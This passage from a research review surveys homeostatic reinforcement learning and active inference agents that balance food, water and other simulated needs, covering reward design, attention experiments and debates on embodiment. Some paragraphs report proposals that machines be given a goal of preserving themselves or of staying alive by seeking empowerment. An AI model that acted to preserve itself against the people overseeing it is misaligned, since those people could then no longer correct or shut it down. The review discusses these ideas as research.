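Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, asked when an agent would give up food to help another. In the simplest of their three environments, one agent, the Possessor, had access to food and the other, the Partner, did not. At each step, the Possessor could eat or pass food to the Partner. Each agent's energy was either high or low, and high energy had a 10 per cent chance of becoming low at each step unless the agent ate. The simulation restarted if either agent's energy stayed low for ten steps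 in a row.

Yoshida and Man compared four versions of the Possessor. One was motivated only by its own energy, and another could also sense the Partner's. A third could not sense the Partner's energy, but its drive included the Partner's at half weight:

D = D(own) + 0.5 × D(partner)

The fourth version combined this coupling with the ability to sense the Partner. Yoshida and Man trained each version 20 times with PPO, for 25,000 steps.

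Sensing the Partner's hunger made no difference on its own. The Possessor still rarely passed food, and the runs stayed short. Both coupled versions learned to keep the Partner alive. The one that couldn't sense the Partner passed food often and somewhat indiscriminately, while the one that could passed it more selectively, when the Partner's energy was low.

The drive function explains these results. In this environment, drive is about 3.00 when energy is low and 0.05 when it is high, a difference of about 2.94. If the Possessor's energy is high, passing food carries a 10 per cent chance that its energy will fall, which raises its expected drive by 0.29. If the Partner's energy is low, passing reduces the Partner's drive by 2.94, or 1.47 at half weight, so the Possessor should pass. If both are low, eating reduces the Possessor's own drive by 2.94, more than the weighted 1.47 from passing,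 so it should eat first. If both are high, passing protects the Partner from a 10 per cent risk with a weighted value of only 0.15, less than the Possessor's own 0.29, so it should again eat. Considering only these immediate effects, the weight determines the priority between the two agents. With a weight below about 0.1, the Possessor would have no immediate reason to help.

Without coupling, the Possessor can keep its own drive as low as possible by always eating. Its reward is then zero at every step, so it loses nothing if the Partner starves and the simulation ends, however much information it has about the Partner.

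The other two environments required the agents to move. In the first, the Possessor had to fetch food from one end of a row of five positions and carry it to the Partner at the opposite end. In the second, both agents moved freely over a field, and either could have an accident that left it unable to move until its partner fed it. Runs again stayed short without coupling and became much longer with it, after a million training steps in the row and 20 million in the field. On the field, an agent that helped its partner might later need help itself, but the agents did not learn to cooperate from this possibility alone.

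Real agents can't read each other's energy stores directly, so Yoshida and Man gave each agent an outward "expression", a list of five numbers that a fixed network computed from its energy. The Possessor learned to infer its own energy from its own expression, then applied the same decoder to the Partner's. This works only because both agents' expressions depend on energy in the same way. The table shows the average number of steps the pair survived in the row of five positions, when agents that could sense the Partner received its expression directly.

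| Possessor | With a trained decoder | With an untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Senses the Partner's expression only | 356 | 368 |
| Has a coupled drive only | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| Has both | 2,625 | 1,125 |

A Partner that started at its set point and never ate would die after about 333 steps, so the Possessor without coupling probably did little or nothing for it. Results with the untrained decoder varied widely between runs. Yoshida and Man did not expect this decoder to help the Partner, and they do not settle why it did.

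They conclude that prosocial behaviour requires an extra coupling mechanism. Their results support this for the environments they tested, but the coupling includes the Partner's need in the Possessor's reward. The designers therefore supplied the reason to help and set how much each agent's need counted relative to the other's, while the Possessor learned how and when to help.

### From simulated bodies to robots

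Around 1950, the neurophysiologist Grey Walter built wheeled robots that looked after a single need, using fixed circuits to return to a charging station. Balancing several needs is harder. Yoshida and colleagues give the example of a household robot that has to charge its battery, control its temperature, do the housework and have its parts replaced. They also list a 2024 preprint on robot behaviour among their own extensions of homeostatic learning.

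The simulated animal trained for a long time and started afresh after every death, which a physical robot could not easily do. A designer could train the policy in a simulator first, but the simulator would have to predict how fast a real battery drains and a real motor heats up. An error in the predicted drain rate matters little when the battery is nearly full, but on a long trip it could leave the robot without power.

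### Which signatures have these agents shown?

The table compares the experiments with the six signatures of regulating competing needs. "Not shown" means that an experiment is relevant to a signature but doesn't establish it.

| Study | Internal state | Closeness to danger | Availability and cost | Persistence | Anticipation | New combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cos and colleagues | Shown | Not tested | Not shown | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
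| Laurencon and colleagues | Shown, one need at a time | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* | Not shown | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Yoshida and colleagues, nutrition | Shown | Not tested | Not shown | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Yoshida, moving food | Not tested | Not tested | Not shown | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
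| Yoshida and Man | Shown, for the Partner's need | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

The evidence that priorities change with internal state is fairly good. The two-resource agent doesn't add to it, because walking back and forth on a fixed schedule could also have kept both stores near their set points. Cos and colleagues varied the supply of objects, but they trained the agents in each environment, so the differences between environments don't show that a single agent could take a change in supply into account.

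None of these researchers moved a lethal limit while keeping the deficits the same, although this takes only a small change to a simulation. Dulberg and colleagues came closest to testing new combinations of needs when they fixed one store at a level their networks had never encountered.

*Planning and hierarchical behaviors in homeostatic optimal control* (2025) provides some evidence of planning from a different method. Its agents minimise a combination of homeostatic errors and the effort of moving, and they used planning strategies, such as stocking up, when resources were sparse. However, an evolutionary algorithm or a direct calculation found their policies, so the agents did not learn to plan from their own experience. An agent that always faces the same sparse world can also stock up out of habit, without predicting anything.

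Most of the experiments were easier than real regulation. In their 2025 overview, Yoshida and colleagues write that organisms have to estimate their internal states accurately, deal with processes that run at different speeds, and handle variables that may help or oppose one another. The simulated four-legged animal had exact readings of two stores that drained at the same rate. Yoshida and Man's two agents also had exact readings of their own energy, which drained at the same rate in both.

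Resources were also plentiful. One ball of food replaced what the four-legged animal lost over 33 seconds, and a store at its set point lasted ten times as long, so the animal could usually survive visiting the wrong food first. In the food-and-water world, a single wrong choice can be fatal. Moving the red and blue food to opposite ends of a larger arena would create the same problem for the four-legged animal. Researchers could also vary the distance from test to test to see whether the animal leaves the red food earlier when the blue food is further away.

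## Does it help an agent to attend to its most urgent need?

Most of the agents described so far could read their stores exactly. A real body or robot has noisy signals and can't monitor all of them equally well, so it has to decide which need to measure closely before it decides which to serve. In the food-and-water world, a difference of one unit in each store can reverse which need the agent must serve first, so an agent that misreads both by one unit can serve the wrong need first and die.

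### Beliefs, preferences and precision

Researchers can study this choice using *active inference*, a theory from neuroscience. An active-inference agent holds probabilistic beliefs about its stores, which it doesn't observe directly, and updates these beliefs from its readings. *Precision* is how much the agent trusts a signal.

Suppose a water gauge has six levels. It shows the correct level with probability κ (kappa) and otherwise shows one of the other five at random. An agent that is 80 per cent sure its water is at level 3, and 20 per cent sure it is at level 2, gets a reading of 2. Its belief in level 2 rises to 92 per cent if κ is 0.9, but only to 70 per cent if κ is 0.65.

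The designer gives this agent no reward. Hodson, Grimbly and colleagues (2023), in *Sophisticated Learning*, explain that a set of preferred observations, also written as probabilities, takes its place. A full gauge might have a preferred probability of 0.9 and a low one 0.1. The agent predicts what it would observe under each policy and favours policies with a low *expected free energy*:

expected free energy = risk + ambiguity

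Risk measures how far the predicted observations are from the preferred ones. It is the sum of p × ln(p/q) over all possible observations, where p is the predicted probability and q is the preferred one. The risk is 0.04 if going to the water gives an 80 per cent chance of a full gauge, and 1.03 if staying put gives a 30 per cent chance.

Ambiguity is the uncertainty about the readings that would remain even if the agent knew its true state. For the six-level gauge, it is about 0.5 when κ is 0.9 and 1.2 when κ is 0.65. Other things being equal, the agent therefore prefers situations where its readings are clear.

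The logarithm of a preferred probability works much like a reward. The theory represents needs as hidden states, and the preferences set their priorities. Assigning a lower preferred probability to an empty water gauge than to an empty energy gauge gives water higher priority, just as a larger weight in a drive function would.

An active-inference agent differs from an ordinary reinforcement learner mainly in that it seeks information without a separate bonus for exploring. Hodson and colleagues tested agents on a ten-by-ten grid where resources moved with the seasons. In early trials, an active-inference agent that also planned how to improve its model survived 35 per cent longer, on average, than a reinforcement learner that tracked its own uncertainty. This result is about exploration and provides little evidence about how an agent should rank its needs. *Active inference* (2019), an earlier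 comparison with Q-learning and a Bayesian learner, notes that more sophisticated reinforcement learners might have suited its task better.

### A fixed budget of precision

In *Interoceptive Attention as Dynamic Homeostatic Prioritization in a Foraging Agent*, Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues (2026) asked whether an agent should direct its limited precision to its most urgent need. Their agent lived on a six-by-six grid with two food squares and two water squares. Its food and water stores each fell by one level at every step, and it died if either ran out. Standing on water also caused suffocation, which eased on land. Suffocation made water less attractive but was not lethal. A fourth channel, included as a control, carried no information about any need.

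The precisions of the four channels could add up to no more than 2.60. At each step, the attentive agent estimated which need was furthest from being met and raised that channel's precision to 0.90, leaving about 0.567 for each of the others. Raising the precision made the channel more accurate and made the agent trust it more. A second agent gave every channel 0.65. A third used the same uneven split as the attentive agent but favoured its least urgent need.

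All three agents planned three steps ahead and learned over 100 trials, each up to 60 steps long, what their readings meant. Grimbly and colleagues ran each agent 32 times on each of 11 layouts.

| Agent | Share of trials survived |
|---|---|
| Attends to the most urgent need | 0.414 |
| Attends evenly | 0.199 |
| Attends to the least urgent need | between 0.11 and 0.18 (95 per cent interval) |
| Planner that knows how the world works | about 0.66 |

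Uneven attention therefore helped only when the agent directed it to the right need. The task was hard even for the planner that knew the world, which died in about a third of trials.

The twofold advantage depends on which layouts go into the average. No agent survived where the farther resource was six steps away, and the agent with even attention never survived at medium distances either. On the five easy layouts, the attentive agent survived about 70 per cent of trials, 29 percentage points more than the agent with even attention.

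In a smaller test on three layouts, Grimbly and colleagues varied the precision of the favoured channel. At a precision of 0.65, both uneven rules reduce to even attention, and the agents did equally well. At 0.90, the agent that favoured its most urgent need had a survival rate 44 percentage points higher than the one that favoured its least urgent. The two agents differed only in which need they favoured, so this is the cleanest evidence that the choice matters.

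A test of different budgets is less convincing. With a budget of 3.5, the attentive agent has a precision of 0.90 on one channel and 0.867 on the rest, while the agent with even attention has 0.875 on all of them. The attentive agent's survival rate was still at least 32 points higher. Such a small difference in precision is unlikely to explain this gap, and according to the paper's supplement, the two agents in this test did not have matching architectures.

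### Better sensing or a stronger priority?

Attention could help the agent know its needs more accurately or change how it plans. To separate these effects, Grimbly and colleagues let the agent's beliefs use the change in precision but hid it from the planner. Survival fell by 20 points, about half the benefit. When the planner used the change but the beliefs did not, the agent survived 86.5 per cent of trials on the easy layouts, compared with 69.6 per cent for the full version. The difference was not significant, but it suggests that most of the benefit came through planning.

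The planner mattered even more when the agent began with a model that new observations could hardly change. The full agent then survived 90.5 per cent of the trials counted, while the version whose planner couldn't use the change in precision survived 2.3 per cent.

The formula that the planner used helps to explain these results. According to the supplement, Grimbly and colleagues switched off the part of the score that rewards gaining information, so each policy's score was just the average penalty of the readings it would produce. Let c(s) be the penalty for a reading of level s. If the agent has learned its gauge well, the difference in score between a policy that brings a store to level s and one that brings it to level s′ is

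(6κ − 1)/5 × [c(s) − c(s′)]

Precision therefore acts as a weight on each need. The weight is 0.88 for the attended need, 0.48 for each of the others, and 0.58 for every need under even attention. When an agent attends to its thirst, thirst counts almost twice as much as hunger in its plans, even if the agent already knows exactly how thirsty it is. In effect, the agent plans using a weighted sum of its needs, with weights that change with its internal state.

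A follow-up by the same group, *Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation* (Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues, 2026), supports this reading. It tested an agent that treated the signal from its most urgent need as more reliable, although all its gauges stayed equally accurate. On six layouts, this agent completed a third more of each episode than the agent with even attention. In the main version of the experiment, attention lowered the agent's uncertainty about its needs by only about 0.0014 nats, the unit used above for ambiguity. Complete ignorance about a store with 11 levels would be about 2.4 nats.

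Attention also improved what the agent learned about its gauges, but this doesn't explain its survival. In the first study, after 750 observations, the agent that attended to its most urgent need had a model of its hunger gauge with an accuracy of 0.63, compared with 0.30 for the agent with even attention. The agent that attended to its least urgent need also learned a more accurate model than the agent with even attention, at 0.52, but survived less often.

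### When the most urgent need changes

If one need dominates, an agent may not have to track which is most urgent. Grimbly and colleagues tested an agent that always attended to hunger. On easy layouts, where they judged hunger to be the dominant need, this agent and the attentive agent both survived 83 per cent of trials. When the researchers made hunger and thirst alternate, the attentive agent's survival rate was 23.5 percentage points higher. Tracking urgency is therefore worthwhile when the most urgent need changes, which is also what makes several needs hard to regulate.

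The attentive agent's advantage shrank as food became less reliable. When a food square had a 2 per cent chance of turning to poison as the agent stepped onto it, the attentive agent survived 56 per cent of trials and the agent with even attention survived 22 per cent. When the chance was 10 per cent, they survived 8 and 4 per cent.

In the follow-up, neglecting any of the three needs could kill the agent. To drink, it had to go under water, where its oxygen fell by two levels per step. On land, its oxygen recovered by only one level per step. Grimbly and colleagues compared attention with changing preferences, which made food more attractive to a hungry agent and water more attractive to a thirsty one. Over 11 layouts, agents with neither remedy completed an average of 56 per cent of a 120-step episode, compared with 67 per cent for those with changing preferences alone, 83 per cent for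 those with attention alone, and 94 per cent for those with both. The improvement from changing preferences alone could have been due to chance.

The researchers had picked the original layouts for an earlier task, to separate agents that respond to urgency from agents that ignore it. Attention added about 27 percentage points on those layouts, and between 8 and 15 on 72 layouts chosen without looking at how the remedies performed. The benefit is still clear, but the 27-point figure probably overstates what attention would do in an arbitrary world of this kind.

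Changing preferences added 8 points on the new layouts. On the original 11, it also kept the most endangered need further from its lethal limit, which attention did not clearly do. It helped most on the easiest layouts and had no detectable effect on the difficult ones, where the researchers had expected it to help most.

In both studies, the agent learned its observation model, which describes how each reading relates to its true state. The designers supplied its preferences, the way its body changes from step to step, and the rule for deciding which need is most urgent. In the follow-up, they also gave it a map of the food and water. Grimbly and colleagues describe the routing of precision as "hand-specified" and leave open whether an agent could learn the same rule.

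The rule they chose gives priority to the need with the largest expected deficit relative to its full level. Because every lethal limit was at zero, a larger deficit always meant a need was closer to its limit, so the experiments can't show whether the agent responds to danger or to deficit. The rule also doesn't account for distance. In the food-and-water world, where serving the larger deficit first can be fatal, extra attention to that deficit would push the agent towards the wrong choice. A planner that looks only three steps ahead would not foresee the agent's death on the four-step walk back.

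### Earlier models and a proposed framework

Researchers had used active inference to explain bodily regulation for about a decade before these experiments. *Active Inference, homeostatic regulation and adaptive behavioural control* (Pezzulo, Rigoli and Friston, 2015) uses it to describe reflexes, habits and goal-directed behaviour in a single scheme. *Active interoceptive inference and the emotional brain* describes how the brain might control blood pressure or blood sugar by sending out a prediction of the desired level, which reflexes then fulfil.

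Most simulations of these ideas covered one need at a time. *Allostatic Self-efficacy* presents a model in which the set point of a single bodily variable rises from 1 to 2 before a predicted disturbance, but the prediction comes from outside the model. In 2022, Tschantz and colleagues simulated body temperature regulation, first by reflex, then by anticipation and finally by planned action. *On the Minimal Theory of Consciousness Implicit in Active Inference* (2024) reports that altering the precision of the bodily signal changed the model's sensitivity to its internal state and made regulation fail. This result shows why precision matters, but an agent with only one need does not have to choose where to direct it.

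Khan and Lowe (2024), in *Surprise! Using Physiological Stress for Allostatic Regulation Under the Active Inference Framework*, gave an agent needs for energy and company. It could eat, play or explore, and it could sense only whether each store was below its set point. They weighted hunger more heavily than loneliness and added a simulated stress hormone, which rose with the agent's prediction errors and indecision. The hormone shifted a set point and changed how fast the agent learned. Khan and Lowe report that this improved long-term regulation. Grimbly's agent, by contrast, responded to need rather than surprise, and it adjusted how much it relied on each signal rather than its targets.

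Solms, Grimbly and colleagues (2026) draw larger conclusions from the same line of work in *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent*. They argue that an agent must keep its needs distinct, because avoiding flames does nothing for an animal that is suffocating. This is a good argument against a fixed weighted sum of needs, although they accept that the agent must still compare its policies by a single number. They also suggest that such an agent may plausibly feel something. The survival results don't test this suggestion, since a changing weight on each need could produce the same advantage.

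Candia-Rivera (2026), in *Interoceptive machine framework*, proposes a broader design with three modules. A homeostatic module keeps internal variables within their limits, an allostatic module predicts threats to them, and an "enactive" module explores to gain information. The agent chooses the action with the highest value of

w₁ × (homeostatic value) + w₂ × (allostatic value) + w₃ × (exploration value)

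The three weights add up to 1 and change with the agent's safety margin, the threats it predicts and its uncertainty. Unlike active inference, which puts everything into one objective, this design has separate parts that an engineer can inspect and test. But the paper doesn't give a formula for how the weights should change, and that formula would determine the agent's priorities.

Candia-Rivera intends the homeostatic module to impose hard limits, so that success at a task can't make up for a dangerous internal state. The published formulas don't guarantee this. One only subtracts a finite penalty from the task reward for internal deviations, and the weighted sum has the same weakness unless the agent first rules out unsafe actions. In this framework, a worsening internal state can also make the agent either more cautious or more exploratory, and the designer has to choose which.

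The paper proposes the framework but reports no experiment. It describes a useful test that compares the full agent with versions that have only one or two of the modules, while disturbing the agent's internal state and changing its environment. Candia-Rivera predicts that the full agent will outperform every reduced version on tasks that require stability, adaptation and exploration together.

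## Can an agent learn its own priorities, or must they be given?

The agents in these experiments learned a good deal about their worlds, but their designers usually decided how much each need mattered. An agent could learn four things about its needs. The first three are how to satisfy a need (for example, the way to water), when to stop eating and go to drink, and how much weight each need should have. The fourth is that something is a need at all. For example, an agent could discover that its motor fails above a certain temperature without being told to monitor temperature.

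Ordinary reinforcement learning can find routes and timing, but it can't choose how much weight to give each need, because those weights define the reward it maximises. Suppose an agent can collect either 10 units of food or 2 of water in the same time, and may divide a total weight of 1 between them. If it picks the weights that earn the most reward, it puts all the weight on food, earns 10 and dies of thirst. To learn sensible weights, it needs a standard outside the reward. Researchers have used reproduction, a score the designer chooses, the agent's experience of shortage, and survival.

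### Evolving the reward

Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, asked whether learning could occur "given only natural selection as feedback". Their simulated creatures lived among plants, carnivores, walls and trees that gave shelter. Each creature had two small neural networks. The action network chose its movements and changed with experience. The evaluation network, which the creature inherited and which stayed the same for life, used what the creature sensed to rate its situation with a single number, E.

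The creature learned from the change in its evaluation:

r = E(now) − E(one step earlier)

This is the drive-reduction reward with E in place of −D, except that evolution sets E. A positive r makes the creature more likely to repeat its last action in that situation, and a negative r makes it less likely. A creature that inherits a bad evaluation network learns harmful behavior and tends to leave fewer descendants.

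Ackley and Littman found that learning and evolution together were more successful than either alone at producing populations that survived to the end of the simulation. But they reported no statistical tests and few of their settings, as Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) point out in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo rebuilt the simulated world on a 100-by-100 grid, where a creature died if its health or energy reached zero. They ran 4,000 trials of each design and recorded how long the population lasted, up to 2,000 steps.

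| Design | Average steps survived by the population |
|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 |
| Learning only | 1,015 |
| Fixed networks | 905 |
| Random movement | 864 |
| Evolution only | 837 |

Combining evolution and learning again worked best, but evolution contributed little. Populations with both lasted 170 steps longer than those with fixed networks, and populations that learned without inheritance lasted 109 steps longer. Evolution alone did worse than random movement. Half of the populations with both had died out by step 888, so evolution had little time to improve them.

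Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo also replaced the networks with short lists of soft if-then rules. Populations using these rules lasted an average of 1,277 steps with both learning and evolution, and 1,149 with learning alone.

The type of evaluation limits the priorities that can evolve. Each network in the rebuilt world had a single layer, so E depended on a weighted sum of the inputs, which included health and energy. Evolution could set how much a unit of energy was worth relative to a unit of health, but that rate was the same for a starving creature as for a well-fed one. The rule lists don't have this restriction, because a different rule can take effect when energy is low. This might help explain why they did better, but we can't tell from survival times alone which priorities evolved.

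### Searching for the best reward

A designer can also search for a good reward directly. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, define the optimal reward as

r* = the reward function r with the highest average F(h)

Here h is the full history of an agent that learns only from the reward r in a randomly chosen environment, and F is *fitness*, the score the designer cares about. For each candidate reward, the search runs the agent for full lifetimes in many environments, averages the fitness, and keeps the reward with the highest average.

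Singh and colleagues tested this on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. Eating raised fitness by 1 and stopped the agent's hunger for one step. Drinking added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent couldn't eat. After a drink, thirst returned with a probability of 10 per cent at each step. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned a value to the four combinations of hunger and thirst. Each agent lived for 75,000 steps. The best reward was:

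| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The search therefore found a penalty of 0.04 for being thirsty while hungry, although fitness didn't take water into account. Every reward function that outperformed the best one based on eating alone penalized thirst. If the penalty was too large, the agent kept its thirst down but didn't eat often enough. In the bottom row, the agent oddly gets more reward for being fed and thirsty than for being fed and not thirsty, but these states are rare because it is fed for only one step at a time.

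The thirst penalty helps because the agent has limited time to learn. If it were rewarded only for eating, the agent would eventually learn to drink, but first it would have to happen to drink, walk to the food and eat before its thirst returned. If the food is five steps away, thirst returns on the way about 41 per cent of the time. With a thirst penalty, the agent's reward improves as soon as it drinks. Sorg, Singh and Lewis argue more generally in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* that a well-designed internal reward can help an agent serve its designer's goal. The best weights therefore depend on how the agent learns as well as on its body, and a faster learner might need different ones.

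Barto, Singh and Lewis, in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, describe a search over 54,000 reward functions for an agent that had to open a closed box and eat at the next step, before the food escaped. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 of the agent's 20,000 steps. The best function for this version rewarded something other than hunger or thirst, giving a hungry agent −0.01 when one box was half open and −0.05 otherwise. The agent therefore learned to open boxes while they were empty, and could feed itself as soon as food appeared.

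This behaviour looks like curiosity, and nobody specified it in advance. But the designers had limited the candidate rewards to combinations of hunger and the state of the boxes. If the agent had also needed salt, none of those rewards could have depended on it. The search also required many simulated lifetimes. Testing 54,000 rewards in 200 environments for 20,000 steps each takes 216 billion steps, and the researchers repeated the process for different learning settings.

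The designer also has to know what to count as fitness. Bailey (2024), in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, notes that specifying this works well for tasks with clear goals, such as getting the highest score in a game, but that in complex open-ended environments it is often impossible to know which reward functions are relevant. Bailey's simulation therefore combines reinforcement learners with a simplified evolutionary process.

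### Adjusting priorities within one life

A robot can't try thousands of reward functions over thousands of lifetimes. *An Adaptive Robot Motivational System* (Konidaris and Barto, 2006) represents a robot's goals as a set of drives, keeps their levels comparable, and adapts their priorities during the robot's lifetime. Any learning method that balances several reward functions can use the resulting rewards.

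The rule for updating a Lagrange multiplier shows how a priority could adapt, though it is not taken from their design. For each need, the designer sets a reserve level and the share of time steps on which the agent's store may be below it. If water may be below its reserve on 5 per cent of steps but is below it on 25 per cent, the rule raises the weight on water. An agent in a dry place therefore comes to give water more weight than it would in a wet one, and the designer does not need to know in advance which it will live in.

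The agent can learn from this rule only after it has run short, which is dangerous if the reserve is small. The rule also fails when a need can't be met at all. If there is no water anywhere, the weight on water keeps rising, and the agent may neglect food that it could have reached. The designer still chooses the reserve and the tolerance, which determine much of the final priority.

In *An Anti-Hebbian Learning Rule to Represent Drive Motivations for Reinforcement Learning*, Kompella, Kazerounian and Schmidhuber instead have the agent learn its drive from the stimuli it receives. They use minor component analysis, which finds the combination of inputs that varies least. With two unrelated inputs, it puts all the weight on the one that varies less. A stimulus that the agent seldom receives usually varies little, so it tends to get a large weight. Rarity is a reasonable guide to need if the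 agent needs all its stimuli about equally often. But a body may use one resource much more slowly than another, and the agent may not need a rare stimulus at all.

### A reward for survival alone

A designer could avoid choosing weights by giving the agent a reward of 1 for every step it stays alive, so that any priorities have to come from the risk of death. Without discounting, the agent's total reward equals the length of its life, and Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo use this equivalence to define their creatures' objective.

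In the food-and-water world, this works well in principle. Suppose the agent is one step from the food with 6 units of energy and 5 of water, and γ is 0.9. If it eats first, it can live indefinitely, which is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. If it drinks first, it survives six steps and dies on the seventh, which is worth about 4.7. It should therefore eat first, and the designer doesn't have to specify how much energy is worth. With 7 units of energy and 5 of water, both orders are worth 10, so the reward doesn't favor either. The same reward would cover a need the designer had forgotten, provided the agent could sense some sign of it.

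These values are hard to learn. Suppose the agent uses Q-learning with α = 1, with all estimates starting at 10. It drinks first and dies on the seventh step. Every earlier step earned 1 and led to a state with an estimated value of 10, so the estimates for those steps stay at 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. Only the estimate for the last action changes. In each later life, the correction can move back by at most one step, so the agent has to die at least seven times before it learns anything about the fatal decision to drink first. Other learning methods pass information back faster, but before the first death, every step still earns the same reward.

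The delay is far longer in a more realistic body. Yoshida's four-legged animal starves after about 6,700 steps without food. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward that far away counts for about 10⁻²⁹ of an immediate one, so an agent rewarded only for survival would have almost no reason to look for food at the start.

One remedy is to reward the agent for being in safer states. If p₁ is its chance of surviving the first step, p₂ its chance of surviving the second, and so on, then

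ln(p₁ × p₂ × …) = ln p₁ + ln p₂ + …

An agent can receive a reward of ln p at each step, where p is its chance of surviving that step. If p is 0.99 when the agent is short of water and 0.9 when it is short of energy, the penalties are about 0.01 and 0.11, which makes energy roughly ten times as urgent. These weights come from the risk of death, but someone has to estimate that risk, usually from the deaths of many agents. The method can also make the agent too cautious. The agent would prefer a certain 50 per cent chance of survival to a coin toss between 20 and 90 per cent, although the toss gives a 55 per cent chance overall.

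A designer can also keep the survival reward and add drive D as shaping:

r = 1 + D − γD′

If the drive after the action, D′, is set to zero once the agent is dead, the discounted sum of the added terms equals the starting drive D₀, whatever the agent does. The best policy is therefore still the one with the longest discounted life, but the agent now gets an immediate signal when it eats. In theory, the designer's set points and exponents affect only how quickly the agent learns, but in practice they may also affect what it does, because its learning time is limited.

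In simulation, Yoshida's 2018 agents learned to eat and avoid poison from a reward derived from survival. In *Emergence of Implicit World Models from Mortal Agents*, Horibe and Yoshida (2024) suggest that such a reward could also produce curiosity, which they object that researchers usually build in, for example by deciding that novelty is good. They propose a "mortal agent", with a memory and a homeostatic reward, that might develop curiosity and an implicit model of its world because both help it stay alive. They offer this as a hypothesis, without an experiment. A homeostatic reward also contains set points, so the agent would still be given its basic needs and would have to learn only its other motives.

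### Is a number labelled "energy" a need?

Some researchers object that these agents have no needs at all. In most simulations, "energy" is a number in a program, and when it reaches zero, the program restarts the agent unharmed with a full store. Each time the four-legged animal's simulated body died, the animal started afresh with the same neural network, which had learned from the experience.

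The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo argued in *Organismically-Inspired Robotics* (2003) that an organism constantly rebuilds itself and would cease to exist if it stopped. Events can therefore be good or bad for it, by helping or hindering this process. An ordinary robot doesn't have to do anything to go on being a robot. If its designer calls one of its variables "hunger", the variable's importance comes from the designer.

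Kingson Man and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio argued in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019) that an intelligent machine should have the goal of preserving itself, as organisms do. They also argued that feelings inform an organism about the state of its body, which can be harmed. They therefore proposed building robots from soft, vulnerable materials with many sensors. Unlike Di Paolo, they did not require the machine to build itself.

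*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025) defines vulnerability in terms that also apply to simulated agents. An agent is *sensitive* to part of its environment if that part can change how its sensors, policy or actuators work. It is *mortal* if it can enter a state that it can't recover from and that no outside reset will rescue it from. It has lost its *integrity* once such a state is inevitable, meaning that it has left the viability kernel. It is *vulnerable* to the extent that its sensitivity can threaten its integrity. By these definitions, embodiment is a matter of degree. A simulated agent that must find some resource to keep its eyesight sharp is more embodied than one whose sensors always work.

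Christov-Moore and colleagues argue that a mortal agent should seek *empowerment*, the capacity to influence which future states it reaches. If each action has only one possible result, an agent's empowerment over n steps is the logarithm of the number of different states it can reach in n steps. A dead agent has zero empowerment, because every action leaves it dead. Seeking empowerment therefore gives an agent a reason to stay alive without the designer having to weight its needs, but the designer still has to choose n. With n = 1, the doomed agent with 2 units of energy and 4 of water can reach three different states, so its empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, the same as a healthy agent's in the same place. With n = 7, every doomed agent in that world has zero empowerment.

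Christov-Moore and colleagues also argue that such an agent may come to care for others, since reliable partners give it more options. This is the weakest step in their argument, because an agent can often gain more options by taking a rival's resources. The researchers reply only that this is "frequently maladaptive" in the long run. Yoshida and Man's agents could have benefited from keeping each other alive, but they didn't learn to do so until the designers added the partner's need to the reward. Those agents were not maximising empowerment, so the result doesn't refute the argument, but it shows that shared danger doesn't always lead agents to help each other.

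A functionalist would reply to Di Paolo that regulation depends on causal organisation and not on what a system is made of. On this view, a variable is a need if leaving certain limits stops the system from working and the system's own actions can prevent this, so a simulated battery's charge can be a need of a simulated robot. The reply is convincing for regulation, which concerns what a system does, but it doesn't show that the outcome matters *to* the system, which is largely what Di Paolo's argument is about. It still helps to clarify the disagreement, because resets, damage and self-repair are differences in causal organisation that researchers can build into some agents and leave out of others.

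### Differences an experiment could detect

An experimenter could change a variable's consequences without changing the reward. Suppose an agent with a drive-based reward has learned to drink, and lack of water then becomes harmless. The agent will go on drinking, because its reward still depends on the number labelled "water". An agent rewarded only for survival would no longer gain anything by drinking and could learn to stop. The opposite change is more important for safety. If overheating becomes lethal but the drive function doesn't include temperature, an agent with a drive-based reward gets no direct reward for cooling down, even though it now needs to.

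Removing the resets would test whether an agent can learn about danger from near misses, since it could no longer learn from its own death. Researchers would have to compare many agents that each live once and start with no knowledge from earlier lives.

Damage that impairs regulation can also make a survivable delay fatal. Suppose that in the food-and-water world, any move takes two steps if either store is below 3 units when the agent starts it. An agent that walks steadily back and forth leaves the water with 6 units of energy and starts its last move towards the food with 3, so the rule never affects it. If it pauses for one step along the way, it would still reach the food with 1 unit of energy and 5 of water without the damage, and survive. With the damage, its last move takes two steps, so it arrives with only 4 units of water. It then slows down again on the way back to the water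 and dies.

Both versions have the same stores and lethal limits, and the same drive at the moment of the pause. An agent that had learned how damage works should therefore avoid a pause that an undamaged agent could safely take. Researchers could test whether vulnerability changes agents' priorities by training agents under each rule and then offering both groups something new to explore halfway between the food and the water.

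## Do language-model agents balance bounded needs, and would that make them safer?

Most of the agents described so far learned to regulate their needs by trial and error. A language-model agent starts with a neural network already trained to continue text. A program describes the situation in words, the model writes an action, and the program carries it out and reports the result. The network's weights don't change during this process, so the model can learn about its needs only from the text it receives.

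Some researchers think bounded needs would make AI systems safer, because an agent that can have enough of everything has no reason to pursue anything without limit. For language models, any safety benefit depends partly on whether they can keep to a bounded target.

### Keeping two quantities near their targets

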